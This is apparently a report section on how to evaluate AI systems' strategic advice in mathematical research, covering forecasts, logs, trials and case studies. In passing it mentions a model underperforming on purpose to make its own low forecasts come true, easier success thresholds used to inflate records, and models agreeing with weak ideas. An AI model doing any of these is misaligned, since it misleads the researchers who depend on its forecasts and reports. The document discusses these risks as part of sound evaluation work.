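Instead of recommending one plan, a system could list several and state the probability that each will lead to a proof within a fixed budget. Other people or systems would then try all of them. The usual measure of such forecasts is the Brier score,

B = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²,

where N is the number of approaches, pᵢ is the forecast for approach i, and yᵢ is 1 if that approach works and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 80 percent contributes 0.04 to the sum if the approach works and 0.64 if it fails. Someone who always answers 50 percent scores exactly 0.25.

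Exaggerating a forecast makes its score worse on average. If an approach has probability q of working, a forecast of p has an expected score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals q. But the second term is close to zero whenever success is nearly impossible or nearly certain, and a system could get an excellent score by listing hopeless approaches and predicting that they will fail. So for a fair comparison, all the systems should forecast the same list of approaches.

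*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* applied the Brier score to ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra's forecasts for 87 open conjectures, of which the model resolved nine. The model had given the conjectures an average 62 percent chance of being resolved, and its forecasts scored 0.351. Answering 50 percent every time would have scored better, and answering 10 percent every time would have scored about 0.09.

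The model's ranking of the conjectures was more useful than its percentages. For a randomly chosen pair of one resolved and one unresolved conjecture, the chance that the model gave the resolved one the higher forecast was about 71 percent, counting ties as half. The model resolved four of the 17 conjectures that it had rated at 75 percent or more, compared with five of the other 70. A mathematician with many problems to choose from could reasonably start with the ones the model ranks highest and ignore its probabilities.

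These forecasts were about whole problems, so they don't show whether the model can tell a good approach from a bad one. It repeatedly mistook a plausible reduction for a full proof, which hints that it struggles with this. One conjecture it rated at 90 percent reduced to a set of inequalities it could not prove.

The same family of models also made the forecasts and did the work. A system in that position could make its low forecasts come true by not trying very hard.

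*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) avoids this problem by having separate AI agents carry out the proposed work. Six models each read recent papers on language processing and proposed small follow-up experiments, five at a time. They set a threshold for success for each experiment, forecast whether the result would pass it, and ranked each set of five. The other agents then attempted all 415 experiments, including the low-ranked ones that would usually go untried.

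The forecasts were better than a base rate, but not measurably better than those of a fresh copy of the same model that saw only the paper and the proposals. The models had plenty of worthwhile ideas, and the experiment a model ranked first was the AI auditors' top choice more often than a random pick would have been. However, Kanke found no evidence that choosing the model's top-ranked experiment worked better than choosing the first one it wrote down.

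The experiments also show that whether a proposal succeeds can depend on how it defines success. For one paper, four sets of proposals included nearly the same test, and reviewers read all four results as supporting the hypothesis. Three sets required a difference of 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth required 8 and failed. In mathematics, a system could similarly improve its record by choosing an easier goal, such as proving a special case.

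Training can improve forecasts of this kind. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), small models learned to predict which research ideas would perform better. Their Brier scores fell from about 0.25, the score for always answering 50 percent, to between 0.16 and 0.21. This work was also outside mathematics.

Testing every proposed strategy for a proof would be harder than running every small experiment. A small experiment gives a result within an afternoon, but an approach to a theorem that has failed for a week may still work in the second. Forecasts of whether an approach will work would have to specify a time limit, and some good but slow approaches would count as failures.

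### Recording who decided what

For a single long project, the most practical method is to log and classify each human intervention. The operators' directives in the Grothendieck run made this possible. A useful log records whether each intervention changed the goal, the approach or one step, whether it contained any new mathematics, and whether the system already had the information it needed to make the change itself.

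Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Mathematician as a Partner in Advancing Mathematical Discovery*, studied a problem in homogenization theory, which concerns the large-scale behaviour of materials with fine structure. They examined how their AI system reasoned on its own, then used targeted human interventions to organise the work into manageable subgoals, which led to a complete proof. But this is one case, and a log of the interventions is not enough to establish what would have happened without them.

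Other accounts mostly describe personal experience. In *Solving a Research Problem in Mathematical Statistics with AI Assistance* (2025), a researcher with about 15 years of experience reports that AI made valuable suggestions and greatly sped up the work, but thinks it would be effectively impossible to use the tools properly for advanced research without such training. Both claims are plausible, but the speed-up is one person's impression, with no comparison to similar work done without AI.

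Many papers now briefly state how their authors used AI. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a survey of recent preprints, found 1,225 papers that report AI involvement in constructing proofs. The count includes only what authors chose to report, and it doesn't show how often the AI picked the approach.

Some papers make this fairly clear. Kwan and Pham (2026), in *Nonlinear Lower-Tail Large Deviations at Criticality*, study the probability that a random network contains no triangles. They explain that they first reduced one difficult optimization problem to finding a suitable "certificate" function, then used AI tools and heavy computation to find the function and verify its properties. They appear to have chosen the approach themselves and used AI to help with a well-defined search.

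*Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* states that its authors used AI for feedback on their research methodology and for help with writing prompts. This statement is harder to interpret because feedback on methodology could mean anything from a small correction to a new design for the whole study.

Jiang and colleagues argue that evaluations should take human intervention into account, since a checked proof doesn't show who contributed what. Counting interventions is not enough, because one instruction to prove the opposite statement can matter more than thirty requests to tidy up a lemma. People can also easily lower the count by putting all the guidance in the first prompt or in the harness, where it no longer looks like an intervention. Companies have a reason to play down human help, and mathematicians may have one to play down the AI's.

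Most statements also omit the advice that people rejected, although a fair assessment needs it. Interactive systems could record rejected advice automatically. In *MathCoPilot*, an agent proposes several strategies for a proof, and the mathematician edits, merges or discards them before choosing one. If the developers saved those choices and later tried some of the discarded strategies, they would have much better evidence of how good the advice was.

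### Correctness and perceived helpfulness

Researchers can also ask users whether the advice helped. *Evaluating Language Models for Mathematics through Interactions* (Collins, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) was an early study to ask this separately from whether the answer was correct. Participants, from undergraduates to professors, used InstructGPT, ChatGPT and GPT-4 to help prove undergraduate-level theorems. Without knowing which model they were using, they gave each response separate marks from 0 to 6 for mathematical correctness and helpfulness.

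Marks for correctness and helpfulness were closely related, with a correlation of 0.83, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. But some answers got full marks for correctness and only 3 for helpfulness, often because they were too long. One answer from GPT-4 got 2 for correctness because of several critical errors, but 4 for helpfulness. It named the right theorem and contained the structure of a correct proof, so the participant could still use its strategy.

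People can be mistaken about whether they have received help. Some participants who had said beforehand that they were unsure how to solve a problem later marked wrong answers as completely correct. This is a serious weakness in using people's own ratings to measure strategic advice, because they need advice most when they don't know what to do. Collins and colleagues suggest sending the conversations to outside evaluators, who could at least check the mathematics. Developers could also raise helpfulness scores by making a model more agreeable, which would make it less likely to tell a user that a conjecture is false.

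Later studies use harder mathematics, but those that followed most directly have not developed this idea very far. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that a few mathematicians used for their own research. Some made new discoveries with it, and others found it less effective. The developers hope to use the feedback in future benchmarks, but the published examples are selected successes. *MathCoPilot* lets the mathematician choose the strategy, but its tests score Lean proofs and error detection, not the strategies the system suggests.

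### Randomly assigning mathematicians to use AI

Users' opinions can't establish that AI improved their results. To test that, researchers could randomly assign mathematicians to work with or without AI, then compare their results. We know of no such trial with research mathematicians, though one may exist. The trial by Si and colleagues is the nearest equivalent, but it randomly assigned ideas to researchers in another field and did not vary whether they could use AI.

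A trial in mathematics would be awkward to run. Research problems vary widely in difficulty, and many take longer to solve than any trial could last. Participants would know which group they were in, and those in the group without AI might use it anyway. The models would probably also change before the trial ended.

Randomising problems might be easier than randomising people. Each mathematician could choose pairs of lemmas that look about equally hard, and a coin toss would decide which of each pair to attempt with AI. Referees who didn't know the result of the toss would check the proofs. To isolate the effect of strategic advice, the trial would need a third condition in which mathematicians could use AI for calculations and literature searches but could not ask it what to try. Otherwise a large benefit might come entirely from faster algebra.

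Even a well-run trial would treat dropping a hopeless lemma after a day as a failure if it counted only finished proofs, although dropping it is good strategy. People who leave can also distort the comparison. In the language-processing trial, 66 researchers signed up and 43 finished. Those who left did so mostly for personal reasons unrelated to the ideas. But if AI kept people working on problems they would otherwise have dropped, comparing only those who finished could be badly misleading. An organiser who wanted a good result for AI could also choose problems that mostly require long calculations, or count papers written.

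### Testing a solution on related problems

Son, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, propose judging a solution by what else it helps to solve. Their method, called consequence-based utility, is meant for problems whose answer the evaluator doesn't know. A model receives the original problem and a candidate solution, then attempts related questions whose answers are known. If there are K related questions and the model tries each one T times, the score of a candidate C is

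U(C) = (1/KT) Σ v,

where v is 1 for each correct attempt and 0 for each wrong one. The score is therefore the share of attempts that succeed. A correct solution should contain a method that carries over, while a wrong one should mislead the model or give it nothing to use.

One of their problems is to find a number attached to a symmetry group called D₈. The correct solutions show that it equals the number of certain pieces of the group, called left cells, and get 11,504. A wrong solution reaches the same point but then counts something else and gets 170. One of the related questions is to find the corresponding number for another group, E₇. A model that copies the wrong solution will probably count the wrong things again.

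The test used 70 original research-level problems, each with one expert solution, four correct model solutions and five wrong ones. The evaluator GPT-OSS-120B ranked a correct solution first 76 percent of the time with this method and 67 percent when it simply graded the solutions. Picking at random would succeed about half the time, since about half the solutions were correct.

The method was especially good at rejecting plausible mistakes. Depending on the model, it gave above-average scores to only 8 to 14 percent of the wrong solutions. When grading directly, two of the four models gave such scores to more than half of them. Son and colleagues examined 112 wrong solutions that had scored well under direct grading but poorly on related questions. Of these, 80 skipped steps that a reader would need to reconstruct the argument. First Proof's referees had the same complaint about the hard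 steps in AI-written proofs.

The related questions have to be of the right difficulty, because the model answers easy ones whatever solution it has seen and always fails ones that are too hard. On a set of contest problems, direct grading put a correct solution first 94 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent for the method using related questions. Someone also has to write the questions. Experts received about $600 for each problem with its related questions and solutions, although AI-generated questions also gave useful results.

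This appears to be the only one of these methods with a sizeable controlled test on research-level mathematics. But the problems had known final answers, and the test measured whether the scores could separate right solutions from wrong ones, not whether a higher score means a better strategy. Son and colleagues leave unsolved problems to future work. The method could still be useful for judging strategy, since a good approach often solves more than one problem.

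The choice of related questions largely determines what counts as a good approach. Tao's star-shaped proof would do very well on other questions about star-shaped surfaces and badly on questions about thin folded ones. A clever trick that works only once would score close to zero, even if it settled an important conjecture. An author who knew how the scoring worked could also add a page of general formulas to a wrong solution. The formulas might help with the related questions without making the solution any better.

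### Different routes through Euclid

Comparing finished proofs is enough to find out whether AI takes a different route from people. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares AI and human proofs of all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements*. Claude Opus 4.6 proved the whole set three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each proved it once. The models could use only the definitions, Euclid's basic assumptions and earlier propositions, and they didn't see the human proofs.

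The team compared which earlier results each proof cited. They measured the overlap between two proofs by dividing the number of results both cite by the number cited in at least one of them. If one proof cites results A, B and C and the other cites B, C and D, the overlap is 2/4, or 0.5. The average overlap was about 0.68 between two runs of Claude Opus 4.6, but only about 0.37 between those runs and the human proofs.

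Much of the gap arises because the AI's proofs rely more on first principles. About 40 percent of the AI's citations were to definitions and basic assumptions, compared with 13 percent in the human proofs, which more often cite a later theorem that already gives the needed result. Telling GPT-6 Astra to prefer established theorems made almost no difference.

A low overlap doesn't always mean a different strategy, since the human text often leaves basic assumptions unstated. An AI judge compared the arguments themselves, and experts checked some of its decisions. About 68 percent of the Claude Opus 4.6 proofs followed the human route at a different level of detail, about 27 percent took a different route, and the rest had identical citations. The comparison includes only one human proof of each proposition, so it can't show how much two mathematicians' proofs would differ.

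A different route is not necessarily a better one. The newer models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both proved all the propositions, and the checks found no errors in their proofs. Fable took a different route on 7 percent of the propositions and Astra on 35 percent, so measuring strategy by originality would make Astra look five times as good.

The human and AI proofs of Proposition 5.18, which is about ratios, have no citations in common. The human proof assumes the opposite and derives a contradiction, using three earlier theorems. The AI proof works directly from the definition of equal ratios. Some readers will prefer the direct argument, while others will find it tedious to use the definition when suitable theorems are available. Comparing citations can't determine which proof is easier to understand or reuse.

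A problem in Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities*, a report that the developer of this older model commissioned, illustrates the choice. The parabola y = x² − 4 is rotated by 60 degrees about the origin, and the solver must find where the old and new curves cross in the lower right quadrant. Language models usually work out the new curve's equation, substitute the old one into it and solve an equation of degree four. A clever person may notice that the parabola is symmetric, so the rotation has the same effect as a reflection in the line y = −√3x. Points on that line don't move, so the answer is where the line meets the original parabola, which takes only a quadratic equation to find. The reflection is clearly the nicer solution here, but the longer calculation would also work for a curve with no symmetry.

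## How much can one collaboration establish?

Most of the methods in the previous section need many problems or many solvers, but a mathematician who writes about working with AI usually has only one project to describe. Readers can conclude more from it about whether the AI's steps are correct than about whether its strategy is good, because one project contains many steps but very few strategic choices.

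### Three hundred steps and three choices

Suppose an AI system helps with a proof that has 300 checkable steps. It also makes three strategic choices, such as whether to prove or disprove the statement. Every step and choice turns out to be right.

A 95 percent confidence interval shows how much this tells us about the system's underlying success rate. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then n attempts all succeed with probability pⁿ. The exact interval excludes any p so low that a perfect record would have had less than a 2.5 percent chance. The lower limit is therefore the value at which pⁿ = 0.025, or

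p = (0.025)^(1/n),

and the upper limit is 100 percent.

| Attempts, all successful | Lower limit of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% |
| 3 | 29.2% |
| 10 | 69.2% |
| 36 | 90.3% |
| 300 | 98.8% |

The success rate for steps lies between about 98.8 and 100 percent, while the rate for strategic choices could be anywhere from about 29 to 100 percent. A system that chose well only half the time would still make three good choices out of three in one project out of eight. To raise the lower limit for strategy to 90 percent, the system would have to complete twelve projects of this size without a bad choice.

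Even the lower limit for steps is too high, because the formula assumes that the steps are independent. Steps in one proof share definitions, a model, and a mathematician who may correct a mistake before it spreads. Statisticians allow for this by replacing n with an effective sample size, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between steps from the same project. If ρ is 0.05, the 300 steps provide about as much information as 19 independent ones, and the lower limit falls to about 82 percent. A longer proof would hardly help, since the effective sample size can't exceed 1/ρ, which is 20 here. We also can't estimate ρ from one project, because that requires comparing projects.

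A fair count of an AI system's mistakes would include the steps and plans that the author discarded, because the wrong steps have been removed from a correct, finished proof. Even a careful count from one problem does not represent a whole field. A system that handles long calculations with polynomials may do much worse in geometry.

### What one case can show

A single case can still establish several useful things:

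- It can show that something is possible, at least for that user and that system.
- It can refute a general claim. One good idea from an AI refutes "AI never has good ideas", though not "AI rarely has good ideas".
- It can show that a particular kind of failure occurs.
- If the record is good, it can show how a success or failure came about.

One collaboration can't show how often any of this happens. It usually can't show the cause either, or what would have happened without the AI, because the mathematician worked on the problem only once.

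The result of a collaboration depends partly on the user's expertise, and people tend to bring AI the problems they expect it to be good at. Models also change quickly, so a judgment based on one collaboration can soon be out of date. Hofer (2026), in *The Mathematician Leads*, recounts that the model he tried in 2025 helped only with routine tasks, while a newer one became useful in his research on symplectic and contact topology.

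Hindsight is harder to guard against. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) collects case studies from OpenAI staff and outside scientists. In one, Christian Coester of Oxford wanted to prove a limit on algorithms that must respond to each new constraint before seeing the next. GPT-5 removed a technical obstacle by adding a small tolerance, an idea that Coester says "seems obvious in hindsight". He also remembers seeing the number π/2 in a preview of the model's reasoning before he had thought of it. That number became the answer in two dimensions. He says the preview may have helped inspire his plan, but nobody can now find out whether it did.

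### Failures that nobody reports

Reporting bias, which arises when people publish successes and not failures, distorts whole collections of cases. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Tao writes that this bias is severe in much of the public evidence about AI and mathematics, and that people often leave out the number of attempts, the amount of human help and the computing used. He explains in a social media post that a person or company whose AI makes no progress on a problem has little reason to announce it, and that an announcement of failure is less likely to spread.

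Selective reporting can make AI seem much more successful than it is. Suppose AI solves 2 percent of the problems people try it on, and people write about every success but only one in a hundred failures. Out of 10,000 attempts, readers will see 200 successes and 98 failures, so about two thirds of the published accounts will describe a success.

A success rate of 2 percent was realistic not long ago. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* describes a database of AI attempts on Erdős problems, in which only 1 to 2 percent had succeeded. People who followed the news at the time would have guessed a far higher rate. The attempts used models from early 2026 and before, and newer ones may do much better.

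Lists of successes can't correct this. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* lists 50 claims to have settled open problems with AI, and 14 of them concern Erdős problems, so the list partly reflects which problems are popular. Its compilers don't treat it as a count of problems solved. Jiang and colleagues found 116 problems listed under human–AI collaboration on a community wiki about Erdős problems, but we can't infer from that number how many problems people tried.

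*FrontierMath Erdős* calls announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". The benchmark supplies a denominator by fixing its list of problems in advance. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* adds that the companies behind the most impressive results have disclosed little about how they got them. The benchmark's code is public, and each system has a default budget of $300 per problem. The benchmark also requires a formal proof, so a system may fail some problems only because it couldn't formalize its solution.

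Bubeck and colleagues report that, in two of their cases, the problem was the first of its kind they tried. Giving this partial count of attempts is good practice, because it rules out the possibility that the same people tried fifty problems and wrote up the best one. But someone still chose which cases to include in the collection, and half of its 14 authors work at OpenAI.

Unreported failures may weaken AI's strategic judgement as well as our ability to measure it. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, writing in the GPT-5 collection, and the team behind the Grothendieck run all suspect that models lack judgement partly because the literature leaves failures out. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) argues that scientists used to have a good reason not to publish failures, since finding someone else's failed attempt took more effort than repeating it, but that language models can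 now search such records easily.

### Ideas and errors on the record

Bui-Thanh (2026), in *The AI Research Assistant*, gives one of the most detailed accounts of a single project. His subject was Hermite quadrature, which estimates the area under a curve from the curve's height and its first n − 1 derivatives at both ends of an interval. When n is 1, this is the trapezoidal rule from calculus classes. The classical formula for the error requires the function to have 2n derivatives, and Bui-Thanh wanted a formula that requires only n. Two students had worked on this for about ten weeks without AI and solved the cases n = 2 and n = 3.

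Bui-Thanh came up with the main idea, which was to integrate by parts n times and choose the free constants so that the boundary terms match the quadrature rule. He then used Claude and ChatGPT to fill in the mathematics. One of them found a mistake in the students' general formula by testing n = 3, but its corrected version left out some factorials. The other got the formula right. Later, an AI tried to prove a symmetry by assuming it, then tried again with another unjustified assumption. It found a clean proof after Bui-Thanh told it which two formulas to combine.

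The AI also constructed a family of test functions that its human collaborator had failed to find, and it noticed, unprompted, that a certain function integrates to zero. He used that fact to tighten an error bound, by a factor of about three in one example. This one case is enough to show that the AI dropped factorials and argued in a circle, and that it contributed more than routine algebra.

There was also a strategic failure. Bui-Thanh asked for simple formulas for all the free constants, and the AI replied that none appeared to exist. He worked out the first few with its help and stopped when they became too messy. But *From an Elementary Proof of Error Representation for Hermite Quadrature* (2026), the technical companion to his article, shows that the constants describe a shifted Legendre polynomial, a member of a classical family. For an interval from a to b, the polynomial is the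 nth derivative of (x − a)ⁿ(x − b)ⁿ, divided by (2n)!.

The AI's answer was defensible for the separate constants, which do get complicated, but it missed that they have a simple form together. Bui-Thanh had already provided a clue by showing that the polynomial is orthogonal to every polynomial of lower degree, a property that only multiples of the Legendre polynomial have.

In a contrasting case from the GPT-5 collection, the AI supplied strategy and made mistakes in carrying it out. The problem, posed by Erdős, is how large a set of whole numbers can be if ab + 1 is divisible by the square of a prime for every a and b in the set, including when a and b are equal. The numbers that leave remainder 7 when divided by 25 work, because 7 × 7 + 1 = 50, a multiple of 25. They make up 4 percent of all whole numbers, and Erdős asked whether any set could contain a larger share.

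Wouter van Doorn's argument, which uses only the cases where a equals b, gives an upper limit of about 10.5 percent. Sawhney then gave GPT-5 Pro a prompt based on a comment by Stijn Cambie. The model produced the idea that a single unexpected member of the set would severely restrict all the others, which lowers the limit to about 5.5 percent for any set with such a member. Its attempts to go further had numerous errors, but the idea was sound, and splitting the numbers into odd and even brought the limit below 4 percent. Readers can see who contributed what because the transcript and the earlier comments are public. The case is another exception to the rule that AI only carries out human directions.

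Timothy Gowers, a mathematician at the Collège de France and Cambridge, reports mixed results on strategy in the same collection. He wanted to build graphs that look random but have no large clique (a group of points all joined to one another). GPT-5 Pro quickly found problems with his ideas. It pointed out, for example, that the table of connections in his first graph would have very low rank, while a random graph's table would have nearly full rank, so a simple test could tell them apart. But when he offered sketchier ideas, models replied that the ideas worked and gave unconvincing details. He concludes that AI had not yet made a decisive contribution in his own interactions, which is about as much as his evidence supports.

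The collection also includes a case in which an AI's proof turned out not to be new. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes, and it produced an elegant proof of one half of the answer. They were excited until they learned that Noga Alon had published the result nearly three years earlier, with exactly the same proof of that half. This one case shows that experts can mistake a known proof for a new one, but not how often that happens.

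### Whether the guidance made the difference

In the homogenization project from the previous section, Liu and colleagues stepped in because their system, AIM, had failed to solve the problem alone. The task is to approximate an elastic material containing a regular pattern of tiny fluid inclusions by a uniform material, and to bound the error. The experts split the problem into six subproblems, which led to a 17-page proof that the error shrinks at least as fast as the square root of the pattern's scale.

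Surprisingly, AIM was more useful on the three parts the experts rated hard than on the part they rated easy and one they rated medium. They worked out those two by hand because AIM kept making mistakes there. It could therefore be a mistake for people to give AI the parts they find easiest.

In the hardest part, AIM's argument relied on a property it had not proved. The experts suggested three possible tools without knowing whether any would work, and AIM eventually proved the property with one of them, Schauder theory. The suggestion plausibly caused the success, but the guided runs also gave AIM more attempts, and the team kept the best of several proofs. To separate the two effects, the team would have had to give AIM the same number of extra attempts without guidance.

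It is also unclear how much guidance AIM received. According to the overview, the experts supplied only definitions of the tools, but prompts printed later in the paper include lemmas from Schauder theory and part of a derivation, so someone who read only the overview would give AIM too much credit.

The same question arises in a much shorter exchange from the GPT-5 collection. The physicist Alex Lupsasca asked GPT-5 Pro for the symmetries of an equation describing waves around a rotating black hole. After five minutes, it wrongly answered that there were only trivial ones. In a new conversation, he first asked about the simpler equation for flat space, which it solved, and then repeated the original question. This time it answered correctly after 18 minutes.

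Lupsasca concludes that the warm-up mattered. But a second attempt without it might also have worked, especially if the model had again spent 18 minutes on the problem. Lupsasca had also derived the symmetries himself, so he knew the answer. A user who didn't know it might have accepted the first reply and never tried a warm-up.

Hofer is more careful about causes. He turns his corrections of the AI into written instructions, which he calls a research profile. One of them, "An invitation to agree is an invitation to audit," means that the model should check his claims when he asks whether it agrees. Any improvement might come from the instructions, from better models or from his growing skill with them, and he says he has not established that profiles work.

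To find out, he proposes comparing four conditions on later work: no profile, a generic manual, the mathematician's own profile, and another researcher's profile. The last is a particularly good idea because it tests whether it matters whose profile is used. He cites a study of 13 software developers in which generic instructions did best, but the results were inconclusive.

### How much time AI saved

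Bui-Thanh says his project took weeks when it might have taken months without AI. The nearest comparison is the ten weeks his students spent, but they had less experience, and he started with their results. Liu and colleagues write that their ways of working with AI "demonstrably accelerate" progress, though they did not measure how long the work would have taken otherwise.

The boldest estimate comes from Brian Spears, a fusion physicist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. He spent six hours with GPT-5 on work that he thinks would have taken him and two postdocs up to two months, and calls this a speed-up of about 1,000. Three people working for two months is roughly 1,000 hours, so his figures give a ratio closer to 170. The two months is also only his estimate, since nobody did the work without AI.

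Robert Scherrer, a physicist at Vanderbilt University, has a better comparison. He had spent about six months on an integral that arises in the study of cosmic strings, and could solve it only for even values of a whole number n. GPT-5 Pro used a different method to find the behaviour for large odd n in 40 minutes. The odd case may not have been equally hard, and his prompt mentioned the paper with his earlier solution. Still, the AI quickly did something closely related to work that had taken an expert months. Gowers makes a more modest claim, estimating that GPT-5 saved him between one and three hours by finding a lemma he didn't know. This is also a guess, but about a small task he understood well.

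### Filling in the blanks

Hofer objects to public discussion that treats success on one problem as evidence for automation, or one conspicuous failure as evidence against it. The other three works sometimes do this. Bui-Thanh says that his AI's errors match those in a 2023 study of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and that this confirms "general limitations rather than isolated incidents". The match shows that similar errors occurred twice, but it doesn't show how common they are or whether later models make them. He also includes problem formulation among AI's failures, although he chose the problem before the AI was involved.

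Liu and colleagues conclude that the risk of errors makes fully autonomous proofs "impossible", but report that AIM had solved two of four research problems autonomously. Bubeck and colleagues write that none of their results would have been possible a year earlier. That may be true, but they would have had to give the same prompts to older models to test it.

Tao's essay offers a way to limit such conclusions. He writes the claim that AI can do mathematics as a template in which each "some" is a blank to fill in: some AI tools will, at some expense and with some human supervision, accomplish some research tasks in some fields, with some success rate and at some level of quality.

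| | Hofer | Bui-Thanh | Liu and colleagues | Bubeck and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | OpenAI Codex with 2026 models | Claude and ChatGPT, late 2025 | AIM, using o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 | Mostly GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro |
| Cost | Several months of use | About two months of work | Repeated runs | Thinking time for many prompts |
| Supervision | Expert corrects throughout | Expert checks every result | Experts divide the problem and do two parts | From one prompt to long exchanges |
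| Task | Converse of a theorem | General error formula | Error bound | From literature searches to new proofs |
| Field | Symplectic and contact topology | Numerical analysis | Homogenization theory | Mathematics and several sciences |
| Success rate | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Quality | Proof unfinished | Checked by the author | Checked by the experts | New mathematics checked by the authors |

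Some of these entries are less precise than they should be. Bui-Thanh calls both systems "AI platforms" because he thinks the choice between them doesn't matter. But one gave him a wrong formula and the other a right one, so readers would want to know which was which.

His case supports a specific claim like this: in late 2025, Claude and ChatGPT helped a professor who checked their work to extend a result in numerical analysis from two cases to all cases. This is useful to know, but it doesn't show what a student would achieve with the same tools, or what the professor would achieve with them in topology.

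### Getting more out of one project

The easiest improvement is to keep the kind of log described in the previous section and add the exact model, the date and every prompt. The Leiden Declaration, a set of recommendations on AI and mathematics from June 2026, includes a request that authors disclose their tools and computing resources in each paper. With a log, readers can also check the author's summary against the record. However, Coester could not share one of his main exchanges with GPT-5 because of his university's licence terms. Some authors may also prefer to release the log when the work is finished; Hofer, for example, wants ongoing research to stay private by default.

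Before asking for help, mathematicians can also write down which approach they would try on their own, how long they expect it to take, and how likely they think the AI's plan is to work. If Spears had written down his estimate of six person-months beforehand, it would still have been a guess, but the excitement of a quick success could not have influenced it. Hofer similarly records the effect he expects from each change to his profile and the condition under which he should reverse the change.

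Reruns from decision points provide the best evidence about causes. The mathematician saves the conversation just before an important choice, then starts fresh copies of the model from that point, some with the guidance and some without. In an invented example, the model answers Lupsasca's question about black holes correctly in 4 of 20 runs without the warm-up and 15 of 20 with it. The 95 percent intervals for the success rates would be about 6 to 44 percent and 51 to 91 percent. That would be strong evidence that the warm-up helped on that problem. At 18 minutes a run, all 40 would take about 12 hours of computing, and they could run in parallel.

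The team behind the Grothendieck run could also rerun the models from the session before their first major directive, if the models are still available. That would show whether the system would eventually have changed direction without being told. Reruns provide more samples of one decision, but all on the same problem, so they don't show how the model would handle a different one. They also can't repeat the mathematician's part in the collaboration, since the mathematician now knows the answer.

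The blind ratings described in the previous section would also work for a single project. Outside readers would see the log up to a decision, along with the AI's suggestion and a few alternatives, and say which they would try first. Mixing in logs from failed projects would stop them from assuming that every plan worked. Blind rating would be difficult for a famous result because specialists would recognise it. It would work better for ordinary projects, provided people save the logs of the ones that fail.
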